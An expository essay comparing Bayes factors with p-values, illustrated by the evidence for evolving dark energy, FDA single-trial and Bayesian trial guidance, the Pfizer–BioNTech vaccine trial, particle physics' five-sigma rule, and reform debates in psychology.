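For a p-value of 0.05, the evidence against the null hypothesis is at most about 2.5 to 1. The limit is 8 to 1 for 0.01 and 53 to 1 for 0.001. Someone who started with even odds and then saw a p-value of 0.05 should therefore give the null hypothesis a probability of at least 29 per cent. The limit depends on which alternatives are allowed, and *A New Look at Bayesian Testing* (2026) gives minimum probabilities from 22 to 41 per cent for different classes of prior. Someone could claim 6.8 to 1 by choosing the alternative that exactly matches the observed average, but that would be fitting the hypothesis to the data.

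Ruud Wetzels and colleagues compared the two methods in 2011 on 855 t-tests from published psychology papers. The p-values and default Bayes factors almost always agreed about which hypothesis the data favoured, but they often disagreed about how strongly, and the evidence usually looked stronger as a p-value. Of the results with p-values between 0.01 and 0.05, 70 per cent had Bayes factors of less than 3 to 1, which counts as only "anecdotal" evidence.

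### Is dark energy changing?

Cosmologists have a current example in which the stakes are higher. The expansion of the universe is speeding up, and dark energy is the name for whatever causes this. In the standard model it is a cosmological constant, whose density never changes. Cosmologists describe dark energy by $w$, its pressure divided by its energy density, which is always −1 for a cosmological constant. The usual rival model lets it change:

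$$w(a) = w_0 + w_a(1-a),$$

where $a$ is the size of the universe relative to its size today. So $w_0$ is the present value, and $w_a$ determines how different it was in the past. The cosmological constant is the single point where $w_0$ is −1 and $w_a$ is 0, which makes it an exact null hypothesis inside a model with two more free parameters.

The Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI) maps galaxies. Sound waves in the early universe left a characteristic spacing between galaxies, which cosmologists use as a ruler to measure distances. In 2025 the DESI collaboration combined its newest distance measurements with the cosmic microwave background, the radiation left over from the early universe, and reported a 3.1 sigma preference for dark energy that changes over time. This corresponds to a p-value of about 0.002.

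Ong, Yallup and Handley (2026), in *A Bayesian Perspective on Evidence for Evolving Dark Energy*, calculated a Bayes factor for the same combination of data, using the DESI collaboration's uniform priors, with $w_0$ between −3 and 1 and $w_a$ between −3 and 2. The natural logarithm of the Bayes factor, $\ln B$, was −0.57 ± 0.26, where a negative value favours the cosmological constant. This is about 1.8 to 1 for the constant, which is very weak evidence, but in the opposite direction.

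The best-fitting version of the changing model fits much better than the constant, improving $\chi^2$, the measure of fit, by 12.5. Half of that, 6.25, is the gain in the logarithm of the likelihood, so the best values of $w_0$ and $w_a$ make the data about 500 times as probable as the constant does. A frequentist calculates how often two unnecessary parameters would improve the fit this much by luck. The standard approximation gives $e^{-6.25}$, or about 0.002, which corresponds to DESI's 3.1 sigma.

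A Bayesian averages the likelihood over the whole range of the prior. The DESI collaboration estimated $w_0$ as −0.42 ± 0.21 and $w_a$ as −1.75 ± 0.58, but the priors allowed ranges of 4 and 5, so most of the allowed pairs of values fit badly. The averaging must have lowered the gain from 6.25 to −0.57, a drop of about 6.8, or a factor of roughly 900. The same subtraction can be done for the other combinations of data that Ong and colleagues analysed. Three of them add catalogues of type Ia supernovae, exploding stars whose apparent brightness shows how far away they are.

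| Data | DESI's significance | Gain from best fit | Cost of averaging | $\ln B$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DESI alone | 1.7 sigma | 2.4 | 3.8 | −1.47 |
| DESI and microwave background | 3.1 sigma | 6.3 | 6.8 | −0.57 |
| Both, with Pantheon+ supernovae | 2.8 sigma | 5.4 | 7.1 | −1.70 |
| Both, with Union3 supernovae | 3.8 sigma | 8.7 | 7.3 | +1.37 |
| Both, with DES-SN5YR supernovae | 4.2 sigma | 10.5 | 7.2 | +3.32 |

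Once the microwave background is included, the penalty is about 7 whichever supernova dataset is added. With these priors, the fit must improve by about 7, or 3.3 sigma, before the Bayes factor favours dark energy that changes over time. DESI's 3.1 sigma was just short of that.

In a companion paper, *The Bayesian view of DESI DR2 with unimpeded*, Ong, Yallup and Handley (2026) checked whether the frequentist approximation had caused the disagreement. They simulated a million sets of DESI distances in a universe with a cosmological constant and fitted both models to each. Using the simulations instead of the approximation lowered the p-value for DESI alone from 0.093 to 0.066, which slightly strengthened the case against the constant. The Bayes factor for the same data favoured the constant by more than 4 to 1, so the correction slightly widened the disagreement.

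### What happened to the supernova result

With the DES-SN5YR supernovae from the Dark Energy Survey, both methods favoured dark energy that changes over time. $\ln B$ was +3.32, a Bayes factor of about 28. Ong and colleagues used Sellke, Bayarri and Berger's limit to convert this to about 3.1 sigma, well below DESI's 4.2 sigma.

They also found that DESI's distances and these supernovae disagreed by 2.95 sigma if dark energy is constant. The model with changing dark energy did well largely because its extra parameters could reconcile them. But a mistake in measuring the brightness of the supernovae could also cause the disagreement.

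Popovic, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Energy Survey Supernova Program*, reanalysed the supernovae with a new calibration of their brightness. They also corrected an approximation in how the earlier analysis allowed for dust. A smaller error in that analysis, a weight entered as 0.3 instead of one third, had understated the uncertainty in the brightness measurements by about 20 per cent. With the new calibration, the combined evidence for changing dark energy dropped from 4.2 to 3.2 sigma.

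When Ong and colleagues used the recalibrated supernovae, the disagreement with DESI fell to 1.96 sigma and $\ln B$ fell to −0.30 ± 0.19, which is less than 1.4 to 1 in favour of the cosmological constant. The earlier Bayes factor of 28 was no less vulnerable to a calibration problem than the 4.2 sigma result.

Popovic and colleagues also applied Bayesian methods to the recalibrated supernovae, but found odds of about 5 to 1 in favour of changing dark energy. They used narrower priors and added microwave measurements from two more telescopes. Ong and colleagues regard the two results as broadly consistent, which is fair in that both are weak. But the results favour different hypotheses, and a reader who saw only one could easily be misled.

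Larger samples have not yet settled the matter. In *Supernovae Unite*, Camilleri, Lee and colleagues (2026) combined the Pantheon+ and Dark Energy Survey supernovae into a sample of 2,884. Together with data on the microwave background and galaxy distances, the sample gave 3.1 or 3.3 sigma for dark energy that changes over time, depending on how the team measured the best fit. The Bayesian evidence favored it only weakly.

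### Agreement on the estimates, disagreement on the priors

Herold and Karwal (2025), in *Bayesian and frequentist perspectives agree on dynamical dark energy*, addressed a different question from Ong and colleagues, so their findings need not contradict each other. Herold and Karwal estimated $w_0$ and $w_a$ with both methods. The Bayesian estimates averaged over all the other unknown quantities, such as the density of matter, while the frequentist estimates set those quantities to whatever values fitted best. The central estimates differed by at most 0.2 standard errors, and the error bars by at most 8 per cent.

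Neither Bayesian nor frequentist parameter estimation puts extra probability on the cosmological constant. A Bayesian who only estimates the parameters will therefore agree with the frequentist that the constant fits poorly. The two disagree when the Bayesian treats the constant as a separate hypothesis, with its own prior probability, and compares it with the entire range of alternatives.

The agreement about estimates also depends on using fairly flat priors. Toomey, Montefalcone and colleagues based their priors on theories in which dark energy is a slowly changing field (*How Theory-Informed Priors Affect DESI Evidence for Evolving Dark Energy*, 2025). Using data from DESI and the microwave background, they found the cosmological constant 1.3 sigma from the estimate with one kind of field and 1.8 sigma with another, compared with 3.1 sigma with uniform priors. These are distances in the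 posterior distribution, not Bayes factors.

The shift happened because values of $w$ below −1 in the past fit the data better, and simple fields of this kind cannot produce them. A prior that makes such values improbable is reasonable if physicists have good grounds for excluding them, but it will hide the evidence for dark energy that is stranger than a simple field.

Bayes factors can be much more sensitive to the choice of prior than parameter estimates are. In *Exploring the Evidence for Evolving Dark Energy with the Jeffreys Prior*, Layton, Hall and Robertson (2026) replaced uniform priors with the Jeffreys prior, which gives more probability to parameter values where a small change would make a large difference to the data. The estimates of $w_0$ and $w_a$ hardly moved, but the Bayes factors switched to favoring the other model.

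| Supernovae, with DESI and microwave background | $\ln B$, uniform priors | $\ln B$, Jeffreys's rule |
|---|---|---|
| DES-SN5YR | +3.65 | −5.52 |
| DES-SN5YR, recalibrated | +0.33 | −9.18 |
| Union3 | +2.34 | −10.68 |
| Pantheon+ | −1.05 | −10.57 |

In the first row, the evidence went from about 38 to 1 for changing dark energy to about 250 to 1 for the constant. Layton and colleagues explain that the rule puts much of the probability near the point where $w_0$ and $w_a$ are both zero. At that point, dark energy would behave like matter throughout the history of the universe, and the expansion would not be accelerating. The data clearly rule this out, but nobody had proposed it. Wagenmakers and colleagues' test of precognition similarly put much of the prior on effects too large for anyone to believe in.

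Layton and colleagues tested whether the Bayesian evidence survives a change of prior, and found that it doesn't. They do not claim that their prior is the right one or that they have ruled out changing dark energy. The uniform priors are also arbitrary, because no theory sets the limits on $w_0$ and $w_a$. Tightening those limits changed the logarithm of the marginal likelihood by as much as 1.36, a factor of almost 4. With Jeffreys's rule, the same tightening changed the logarithm by only 0.1.

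### The reversal paradox

In November 2025 a statistician turned this sensitivity into a theorem. Lovric (2025), in *The Bayes factor reversal paradox*, used the same model of measurements with a bell-shaped prior, but let the prior have any standard deviation $\tau$. The formula for the Bayes factor stays the same except that $n\tau^2$ replaces $n$. For any result more than one standard error from zero, Lovric proved that there is exactly one value of $n\tau^2$ at which the Bayes factor is 1. Calling this value $k$, it satisfies

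$$(1+k)\ln(1+k) = z^2k.$$

A narrower prior makes the Bayes factor favour an effect, and a wider one makes it favour no effect.

In Lovric's example, 50 measurements have an average two standard errors from zero, for a p-value of 0.046. The Bayes factor favors the null hypothesis only if $\tau$, the standard deviation of the prior on the effect under the alternative, is above about 0.99. An analyst who chooses 0.8 gets a Bayes factor of 0.83 for the null hypothesis, which slightly favors the alternative, while one who chooses 1.5 gets 1.47, which slightly favors the null. Lovric says that both priors are reasonable, yet the analysts reach opposite conclusions from identical data. With 5,000 measurements and a p-value of 0.05, the Bayes factor for the null hypothesis ranges from 0.62 to 20.7 as $\tau$ goes from 0.05 to 2.

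The Bayes factors in the first example are too weak to be called opposite conclusions. A Bayes factor of 0.83 is 1.2 to 1 for an effect and 1.47 is about 1.5 to 1 against it, and neither is worth acting on. With $z$ equal to 2, no prior of this kind can give a Bayes factor of more than about 2.2 to 1 for an effect, so the verdict is easy to reverse because the evidence was weak to begin with. If $z$ were 3, the analyst would need a prior with a standard deviation above 12.7 to reverse the verdict with 50 measurements, and few people would defend a prior that wide.

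The result with 5,000 measurements is more troubling because a Bayes factor of 20 would convince many readers, but it is another case of the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox. Since $n$ and $\tau$ appear in the formula only as the product $n\tau^2$, making the prior ten times as wide has the same effect as collecting 100 times as many measurements with the same $z$. Lovric calls the reversal paradox new because it makes Bayesians disagree with each other at ordinary sample sizes. It is perhaps better described as an exact way to find where a known problem begins. This is useful because a researcher can report the turning point and let readers judge whether a sensible prior would be above or below it.

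Lovric also contrasts Bayes factors with p-values, which he says are the same for all frequentists who have the same data. This is true only if they also agree on the test and the plan for collecting the data. The six flips HHHHHT gave three different p-values, one of them significant.

### What should change

One response to the paradox is to blame the fixed threshold of 0.05. In the table of measurements, a Bayes factor of 1 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.10 with 10 measurements, 0.03 with 100, 0.002 with 10,000 and 0.0002 with a million. If the threshold followed these values, the two methods would never give opposite verdicts in this example. *A New Look at Bayesian Testing* traces the paradox to this dependence on sample size and faults neither school. Lindley himself accepted that no theory justified keeping the threshold fixed.

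Frequentists have their own reason to lower the significance threshold. A test with 10,000 measurements will almost never miss a true mean of 0.1, even if it requires the average to be at least five standard errors from zero, the rule particle physicists use for discoveries. Keeping the threshold at 0.05 would reject about one in 20 true null hypotheses for almost no gain in power. However, a frequentist who wants to match the Bayes factors exactly also has to choose a value for $\tau$, which amounts to choosing a parameter prior.

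Another response is to attribute the conflict to the prior. If theory or earlier research suggests that any effect will be tiny, the prior under the alternative should be concentrated near zero. With a $\tau$ of 0.02 instead of 1, the 10,000 measurements favour an effect by about 2 to 1 instead of favouring zero by 15 to 1. This removes the conflict at that sample size, but a large enough sample will bring it back for any fixed prior.

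In the dark energy case, the lump of probability on the null hypothesis is easy to defend, since a cosmological constant is a definite physical theory that many cosmologists take seriously. The prior for changing dark energy is much harder to defend, because the formula with $w_0$ and $w_a$ is a convenient description that does not come from a particular theory, so it gives no guidance about which values to expect. The Bayes factors of 1.8 to 1 for the constant and 5 to 1 against it are therefore weak evidence about dark energy, and partly reflect the limits chosen for a parameter's range.

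Many statisticians see no real contradiction, because the methods answer different questions. After 501,000 heads in a million flips, the significance test shows that a chance of exactly one half fits the data rather badly. The Bayes factor shows that one half still predicted the result much better than "any chance from 0 to 1" did. Both findings are true, and together they may lead someone to suspect that the coin has a bias of about a tenth of a percentage point. Mayo's severity leads to a similar conclusion for the 10,000 measurements, since it is 0.975 for the claim that the mean is above zero but only about 0.001 for the claim that it is above 0.05.

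Ong and colleagues first wrote that the gap between their results and DESI's was too large to put down to philosophical differences. In a companion paper, they attribute it to the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox and say the only clear consensus about the paradox is that it arises because the two methods answer different questions. The second view fits the numbers better, since a penalty of about 7 from averaging accounts for the whole gap. But this explanation is less reassuring in cosmology than for the coin, because a coin bias of a tenth of a percentage point hardly matters, whereas even a small departure from −1 would mean that dark energy is not a cosmological constant.

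With more data, the two methods should agree. Suppose DESI's estimates are correct and cosmologists collect four times as much data of the same kind. The gain from the best fit would grow from about 6 to 25, while the penalty for averaging would rise only from about 7 to 8, so the Bayes factor would favour changing dark energy by millions to one. If dark energy is instead constant, the gain would probably shrink to about 1. The significance would then usually be below 2 sigma, and the Bayes factor would favour the constant by about 1,000 to 1.

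## Which method is used in which field, and why

Whether a field relies on error rates or Bayes factors depends in large part on the kinds of decisions it makes, although habit and software also matter. Drug regulators have to accept or reject each application on the evidence available. They make such decisions repeatedly, about products whose makers want a particular answer, so they have good reason to care how often their procedure goes wrong. Cosmologists compare a few theories about a single universe, and they can wait for more data before deciding whether dark energy changes.

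### Why drug regulators limit false approvals

In 1962 the US Congress began requiring companies to show that their drugs were effective as well as safe. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) generally took this to mean at least two well-controlled trials, each convincing on its own. According to Eyewire News' *FDA Officially Shifts to One Trial Standard for New Drug Approvals*, the rule protected against a single trial succeeding by chance. Trials normally use a one-sided significance level of 0.025, so a useless drug has a 1 in 40 chance of passing one trial and a 1 in 1,600 chance of passing two.

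These limits hold whatever the company believes about its drug, which is useful when the company also designs the trial. But the regulator can't tell from them what share of successful drugs don't work. In *Goal-Driven Flexible Bayesian Design*, the biostatistician Frank Harrell distinguishes the chance of a positive result when a drug doesn't work from the chance that a drug doesn't work when its result is positive. The second chance depends on how many of the drugs that companies test work. In the following table, a drug that works has a 90 per cent chance of passing each trial.

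| Tested drugs that work | Useless drugs among those passing one trial | Useless drugs among those passing two |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 2.7% | 0.08% |
| 80% | 0.7% | 0.02% |

In *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*, two senior FDA officials announced in February 2026 that the agency would normally ask for only one main trial, supported by confirmatory evidence such as results from a related disease or from similar drugs (Prasad and Makary, 2026). Congress had allowed this since 1997, but the FDA had treated it as an exception. *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports former officials' concerns about how the agency developed and announced the policy.

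The FDA set out the details in a June 2026 draft guidance, *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness*. The law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026) that the appropriate significance level now depends on how probable it was before the trial that the drug worked. A level of 0.025 may be too lenient for a single trial if that probability is low, but the FDA may accept a larger p-value if earlier evidence is strong.

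The table shows why this makes sense. If only 10 per cent of the tested drugs work, a fifth of those that succeed in a single trial are useless, compared with fewer than one in a hundred if 80 per cent work. The FDA is using a prior probability to choose a frequentist threshold. Someone still has to estimate that probability, and Arnold & Porter suggest that companies ask the agency for examples of when it would relax or tighten the threshold.

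### A vaccine trial with a Bayesian criterion

International guidelines have permitted Bayesian methods in drug trials since 1998. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) points out that companies have still rarely used them in phase 3 trials, the large final tests before approval. The best-known exception is Pfizer and BioNTech's 2020 trial of their COVID-19 vaccine.

About 43,000 people took part, half of whom received the vaccine and half a placebo. Because the groups were the same size, each new case of COVID-19 was like the flip of a coin that could land on "vaccine" or "placebo". If the vaccine reduces a person's risk by a fraction $v$, the chance that a given case comes from the vaccine group is

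$$\theta = \frac{1-v}{2-v}.$$

A useless vaccine gives a $\theta$ of one half, and one that prevents 30 per cent of cases gives about 0.41. The companies chose a prior for $\theta$ with a mean of 0.41. It carried about as much information as two cases of the disease, so the data would soon outweigh it.

For the final analysis of their Covid-19 vaccine trial, Pfizer and BioNTech required a posterior probability above 98.6 per cent that the vaccine's efficacy was more than 30 per cent. They planned the analysis for when there were 164 cases, and 53 or fewer in the vaccine group would have met this requirement. By the time they did it, there were 170 cases, 8 in the vaccine group and 162 in the placebo group. The posterior probability was above 99.99 per cent, and the estimated efficacy was 95 per cent.

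The companies chose the 98.6 per cent threshold to meet a frequentist requirement. They also planned to look at the results early, with a stricter criterion, and set the thresholds so that a vaccine with only 30 per cent efficacy would have at most a 2.5 per cent chance of passing at any stage. A frequentist could accept this trial without believing in priors, because its design controlled the error rate.

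### What the FDA asks of Bayesian trials

In January 2026 the FDA published a draft guidance, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), on trials whose main conclusion depends on a Bayesian analysis. It is still a draft and does not bind the agency or companies. Ji (2026) writes in *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* that companies may use Bayesian methods under the guidance but must justify their designs in detail beforehand.

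A company has to state what result will count as success. The criterion usually has the form

$$\Pr(d > a) > c,$$

where $d$ is the size of the treatment's effect, $a$ is the smallest effect that would count as a benefit and $c$ is the required probability. In the vaccine trial, $a$ was 30 per cent and $c$ was 98.6 per cent. The FDA accepts that companies may choose these numbers to limit type I errors, as Pfizer and BioNTech did. But if the prior accurately summarises the existing evidence, the company and the agency can instead take the posterior probability at face value, and decide whether, say, a 2 per cent chance that the drug doesn't work is small enough. They can also take into account how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

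Treating the posterior as the probability that a hypothesis is true is most useful when a trial's analysis includes data from earlier studies. The manufacturer of Rebyota, a treatment that prevents recurrent infections with the bacterium *C. difficile*, included the results of an earlier trial in its phase 3 analysis. The posterior probability that Rebyota was better than a placebo was 99.1 per cent, and the FDA approved the treatment in 2022. The FDA thinks Bayesian methods may be especially valuable for rare diseases and for children, where there are few patients to study.

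Borrowing usually raises the type I error rate above 0.025. The FDA has long insisted on controlling this rate, but it advises against using the increase to measure how much a trial borrows, because it is inconsistent to judge a prior that assumes an effect by what would happen if there were none. It also warns that borrowing could make a trial in children pointless, because the adult results might satisfy the success criterion before any child had taken the drug.

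The remedy is to give the borrowed data less weight. A company can fix the weight beforehand, for example by counting 200 adults as 50 children, or it can use a prior that mixes two distributions, whose weights are updated using the new data. Suppose adult trials suggest an effect of 0.5 standard deviations, give or take 0.1, and we give this a prior weight of one half. The other half goes to a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1. A small trial in children then estimates the effect with a standard error of 0.2. If its estimate is also 0.5, the weight of the adult evidence rises to 84 per cent. If its estimate is zero, the weight falls to 27 per cent. These shifts correspond to Bayes factors of about 5 for the adult evidence and 2.7 against it.

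The FDA wants companies to describe and justify the prior in the trial's protocol, including all the evidence they considered, what they left out and why. This is meant to prevent them from selecting favourable studies. The FDA also wants them to plan analyses with other reasonable priors.

The FDA also wants companies to simulate how well the design would work. A company could draw thousands of possible effects from a pessimistic distribution, simulate a trial for each, and analyse every trial with its planned, more optimistic prior. It would then count how many of the successful trials were of drugs that really worked. If many were not, the success criterion would be too easy to meet unless the optimistic prior was right. The agency is asking how often the method would go wrong, as a frequentist would, but averaging over the effects a drug might plausibly have.

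### Five sigma

Particle physicists normally claim a discovery only when the data are at least five standard deviations, or five sigma, from what known physics predicts. Five sigma corresponds to a one-sided p-value of about 1 in 3.5 million. They call a three-sigma result, with a p-value of about 1 in 740, evidence but not a discovery.

Particle physicists use such a strict rule partly because they look in many places. A new particle may show up as a bump in a graph of collision energies, but nobody knows beforehand where. If there are 100 independent places to look and no new particle, the chance of at least one three-sigma bump is about 13 per cent. The chance of at least one five-sigma bump is about 1 in 35,000. In 1968 the physicist Arthur Rosenfeld estimated that his colleagues were examining so many graphs that they should expect several four-sigma flukes a year.

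For example, in 2015 physicists on CERN's ATLAS experiment found more pairs of photons than expected with a combined energy of about 750 billion electronvolts. The excess was 3.9 sigma at that energy, but only about 2.1 sigma after they allowed for the other possible signals they had searched for. Theorists wrote hundreds of papers about the possible new particle, but the excess disappeared when more data came in.

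Another reason for the five-sigma threshold is that physicists may underestimate their errors. In 2011 the OPERA experiment reported, with a significance of six sigma, that neutrinos had travelled slightly faster than light. The main cause was a badly connected cable. No threshold can rule out such mistakes, but a result well above five sigma can remain significant even if the error was moderately underestimated. If the true error is 1.5 times the stated one, a five-sigma result falls to 3.3 sigma.

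Physicists also want strong evidence because most of the new phenomena they look for are improbable. Under Sellke, Bayarri and Berger's limit, a three-sigma result can favour a new effect by at most about 23 to 1, and a five-sigma result by at most about 45,000 to 1. If the effect had a prior probability of one in a thousand, a three-sigma result could raise it to at most about 2 per cent, and a five-sigma result to at most about 98 per cent.

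These reasons apply more strongly to some discoveries than to others. In 2013 the physicist Louis Lyons therefore proposed varying the threshold, from three sigma for an expected way of producing a known particle to more than eight for neutrinos that travel faster than light. But a single threshold is easier to enforce and prevents a team from arguing for a lower one once it knows its result.

### Why cosmologists use Bayes factors more often

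Particle physicists can repeat their collisions, but cosmologists have only one universe to observe. This difference is often used to explain why the two fields favor different methods, but it doesn't fully explain it, because cosmologists can simulate other universes and calculate error rates from them. Cosmologists also often report results in sigmas, as the DESI team did for dark energy.

A better explanation is that cosmologists and particle physicists usually compare different kinds of hypothesis. Cosmologists tend to compare a few explicit models of the whole universe, and already use Bayesian methods to estimate each model's parameters. Nested sampling can estimate those parameters and the marginal likelihood in the same calculation. Particle physicists searching for a new particle may know neither its mass nor how often collisions should produce it, and a Bayes factor requires priors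 for both. If the data already rule out high production rates, doubling the upper limit of a uniform prior on the rate roughly halves the Bayes factor in favor of the particle.

Some searches have no specific alternative hypothesis. In one, ATLAS physicists sorted collisions into more than 700 classes and looked for any large disagreement with known physics. They could calculate a p-value for each disagreement and then allow for the number of places searched, but they couldn't calculate a Bayes factor without an alternative to compare. If they had found a large disagreement, they could have proposed a theory to explain it and tested that theory on new collisions. Cosmologists have a harder time getting new data, so they often have to test a theory partly on the evidence that suggested it.

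### Bayes factors in psychology

Psychologists often want to know whether a reported effect exists at all, especially now that many famous findings have failed to replicate. Bayes factors appeal to them because a large replication can then provide evidence for no effect. In a review, Rens van de Schoot and colleagues found 1,579 Bayesian articles in psychology from 1990 to 2015, although this figure includes theoretical work, such as models of the mind as a Bayesian reasoner. The free program JASP has since let researchers get a default Bayes factor with a few clicks.

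Some journals have set Bayes factor thresholds for Registered Reports, which are studies a journal accepts on the basis of their plans. *Cortex* has asked researchers who use Bayes factors to be able to keep collecting data until the Bayes factor is at least 6 to 1 in either direction, and *Nature Human Behaviour* has asked for 10 to 1. If the two hypotheses start at even odds, these thresholds correspond to posterior probabilities of 86 and 91 per cent for the favoured hypothesis. The thresholds are conventions, like 0.05, but they keep a study going until there is reasonably strong evidence one way or the other.

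Researchers also misread Bayes factors. In 2022 Tsz Keung Wong, Henk Kiers and Jorge Tendeiro examined 73 psychology publications and found eight questionable ways of reporting or interpreting Bayes factors, each of which occurred more than once. They then surveyed 108 researchers, including specialists in statistics. They were most concerned about researchers treating a Bayes factor as the posterior odds and forgetting that it only compares one hypothesis with another. In 2024 Tendeiro and colleagues reviewed 167 articles and also found signs of misconceptions.

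Mistaking a Bayes factor for posterior odds can be a serious error. If a hypothesis had a 1 per cent chance of being true before the data were seen, a Bayes factor of 10 in its favour raises that to about 9 per cent, but someone who reads the 10 as posterior odds will think it is about 91 per cent.

### Attempts to reform significance testing

In 2015 the journal *Basic and Applied Social Psychology* banned significance tests. The next year the American Statistical Association warned in a statement that p-values don't measure the probability that a hypothesis is true and that researchers shouldn't base a scientific conclusion only on whether a p-value passes a threshold. It did not recommend a single replacement.

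In 2018, Daniel Benjamin and 71 colleagues proposed lowering the usual p-value threshold for claiming a new discovery from 0.05 to 0.005 and calling results between the two "suggestive". Part of their argument was Bayesian. By the limit of Sellke and colleagues, a p-value of 0.05 corresponds to evidence of at most about 2.5 to 1 against the null hypothesis, and a p-value of 0.005 to at most about 14 to 1. Researchers would need samples about 70 per cent larger to keep a power of 80 per cent at the lower threshold.

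Daniël Lakens and 87 colleagues replied that researchers should justify their thresholds for each study. They objected that no single threshold suits every study and that larger samples would leave less money for replications. If missing an effect would do serious harm and a false alarm would do little, a threshold above 0.05 might be reasonable. Researchers who choose their own thresholds may choose convenient ones, so they would have to choose before seeing the data. The FDA's June draft applies a similar idea and has a regulator check the reasons.

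In 2019 Valentin Amrhein, Sander Greenland and Blake McShane argued in *Nature*, with more than 800 signatories, that researchers should stop dividing results into significant and non-significant. They accepted p-values but wanted researchers to report them as numbers and discuss the whole range of effects compatible with the data. The American Statistical Association's journal published an issue with 43 papers on alternatives, and its editors recommended abandoning the phrase "statistically significant". Many readers took this as the association's official position. The association's president set up a task force, which concluded in 2021 that p-values and significance tests are valid tools when people use and interpret them properly.

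None of these proposals has displaced 0.05. Patra and Jha report that since 1998, between 94 and 98 per cent of biomedical papers with p-values have included at least one at or below 0.05, with clusters at 0.05 and 0.001. This figure needs some care, because a paper with many tests will often include a small p-value whatever threshold its authors prefer. But it shows no sign that researchers have become more willing to publish papers without a significant result.

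It is harder to find out how common each method is. In 2016 David Chavalarias and colleagues manually checked the full text of 99 biomedical articles that contained data. Fifty-five reported p-values, four gave confidence intervals for every effect size, and none used Bayesian methods. The sample was small and is now old, so it would have missed the recent growth in the use of Bayes factors in psychology.

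Registered Reports, which journals accept before anyone knows the results, seem to have had a larger effect than any change of statistical method. Patra and Jha cite a study of psychology articles in which the first hypothesis was supported in 96 per cent of ordinary articles and 44 per cent of Registered Reports. Some of that gap may come from researchers using the format for replications or for ideas they doubt. But early acceptance also removes an important reason to search for a significant result, whichever statistical method the researchers use.
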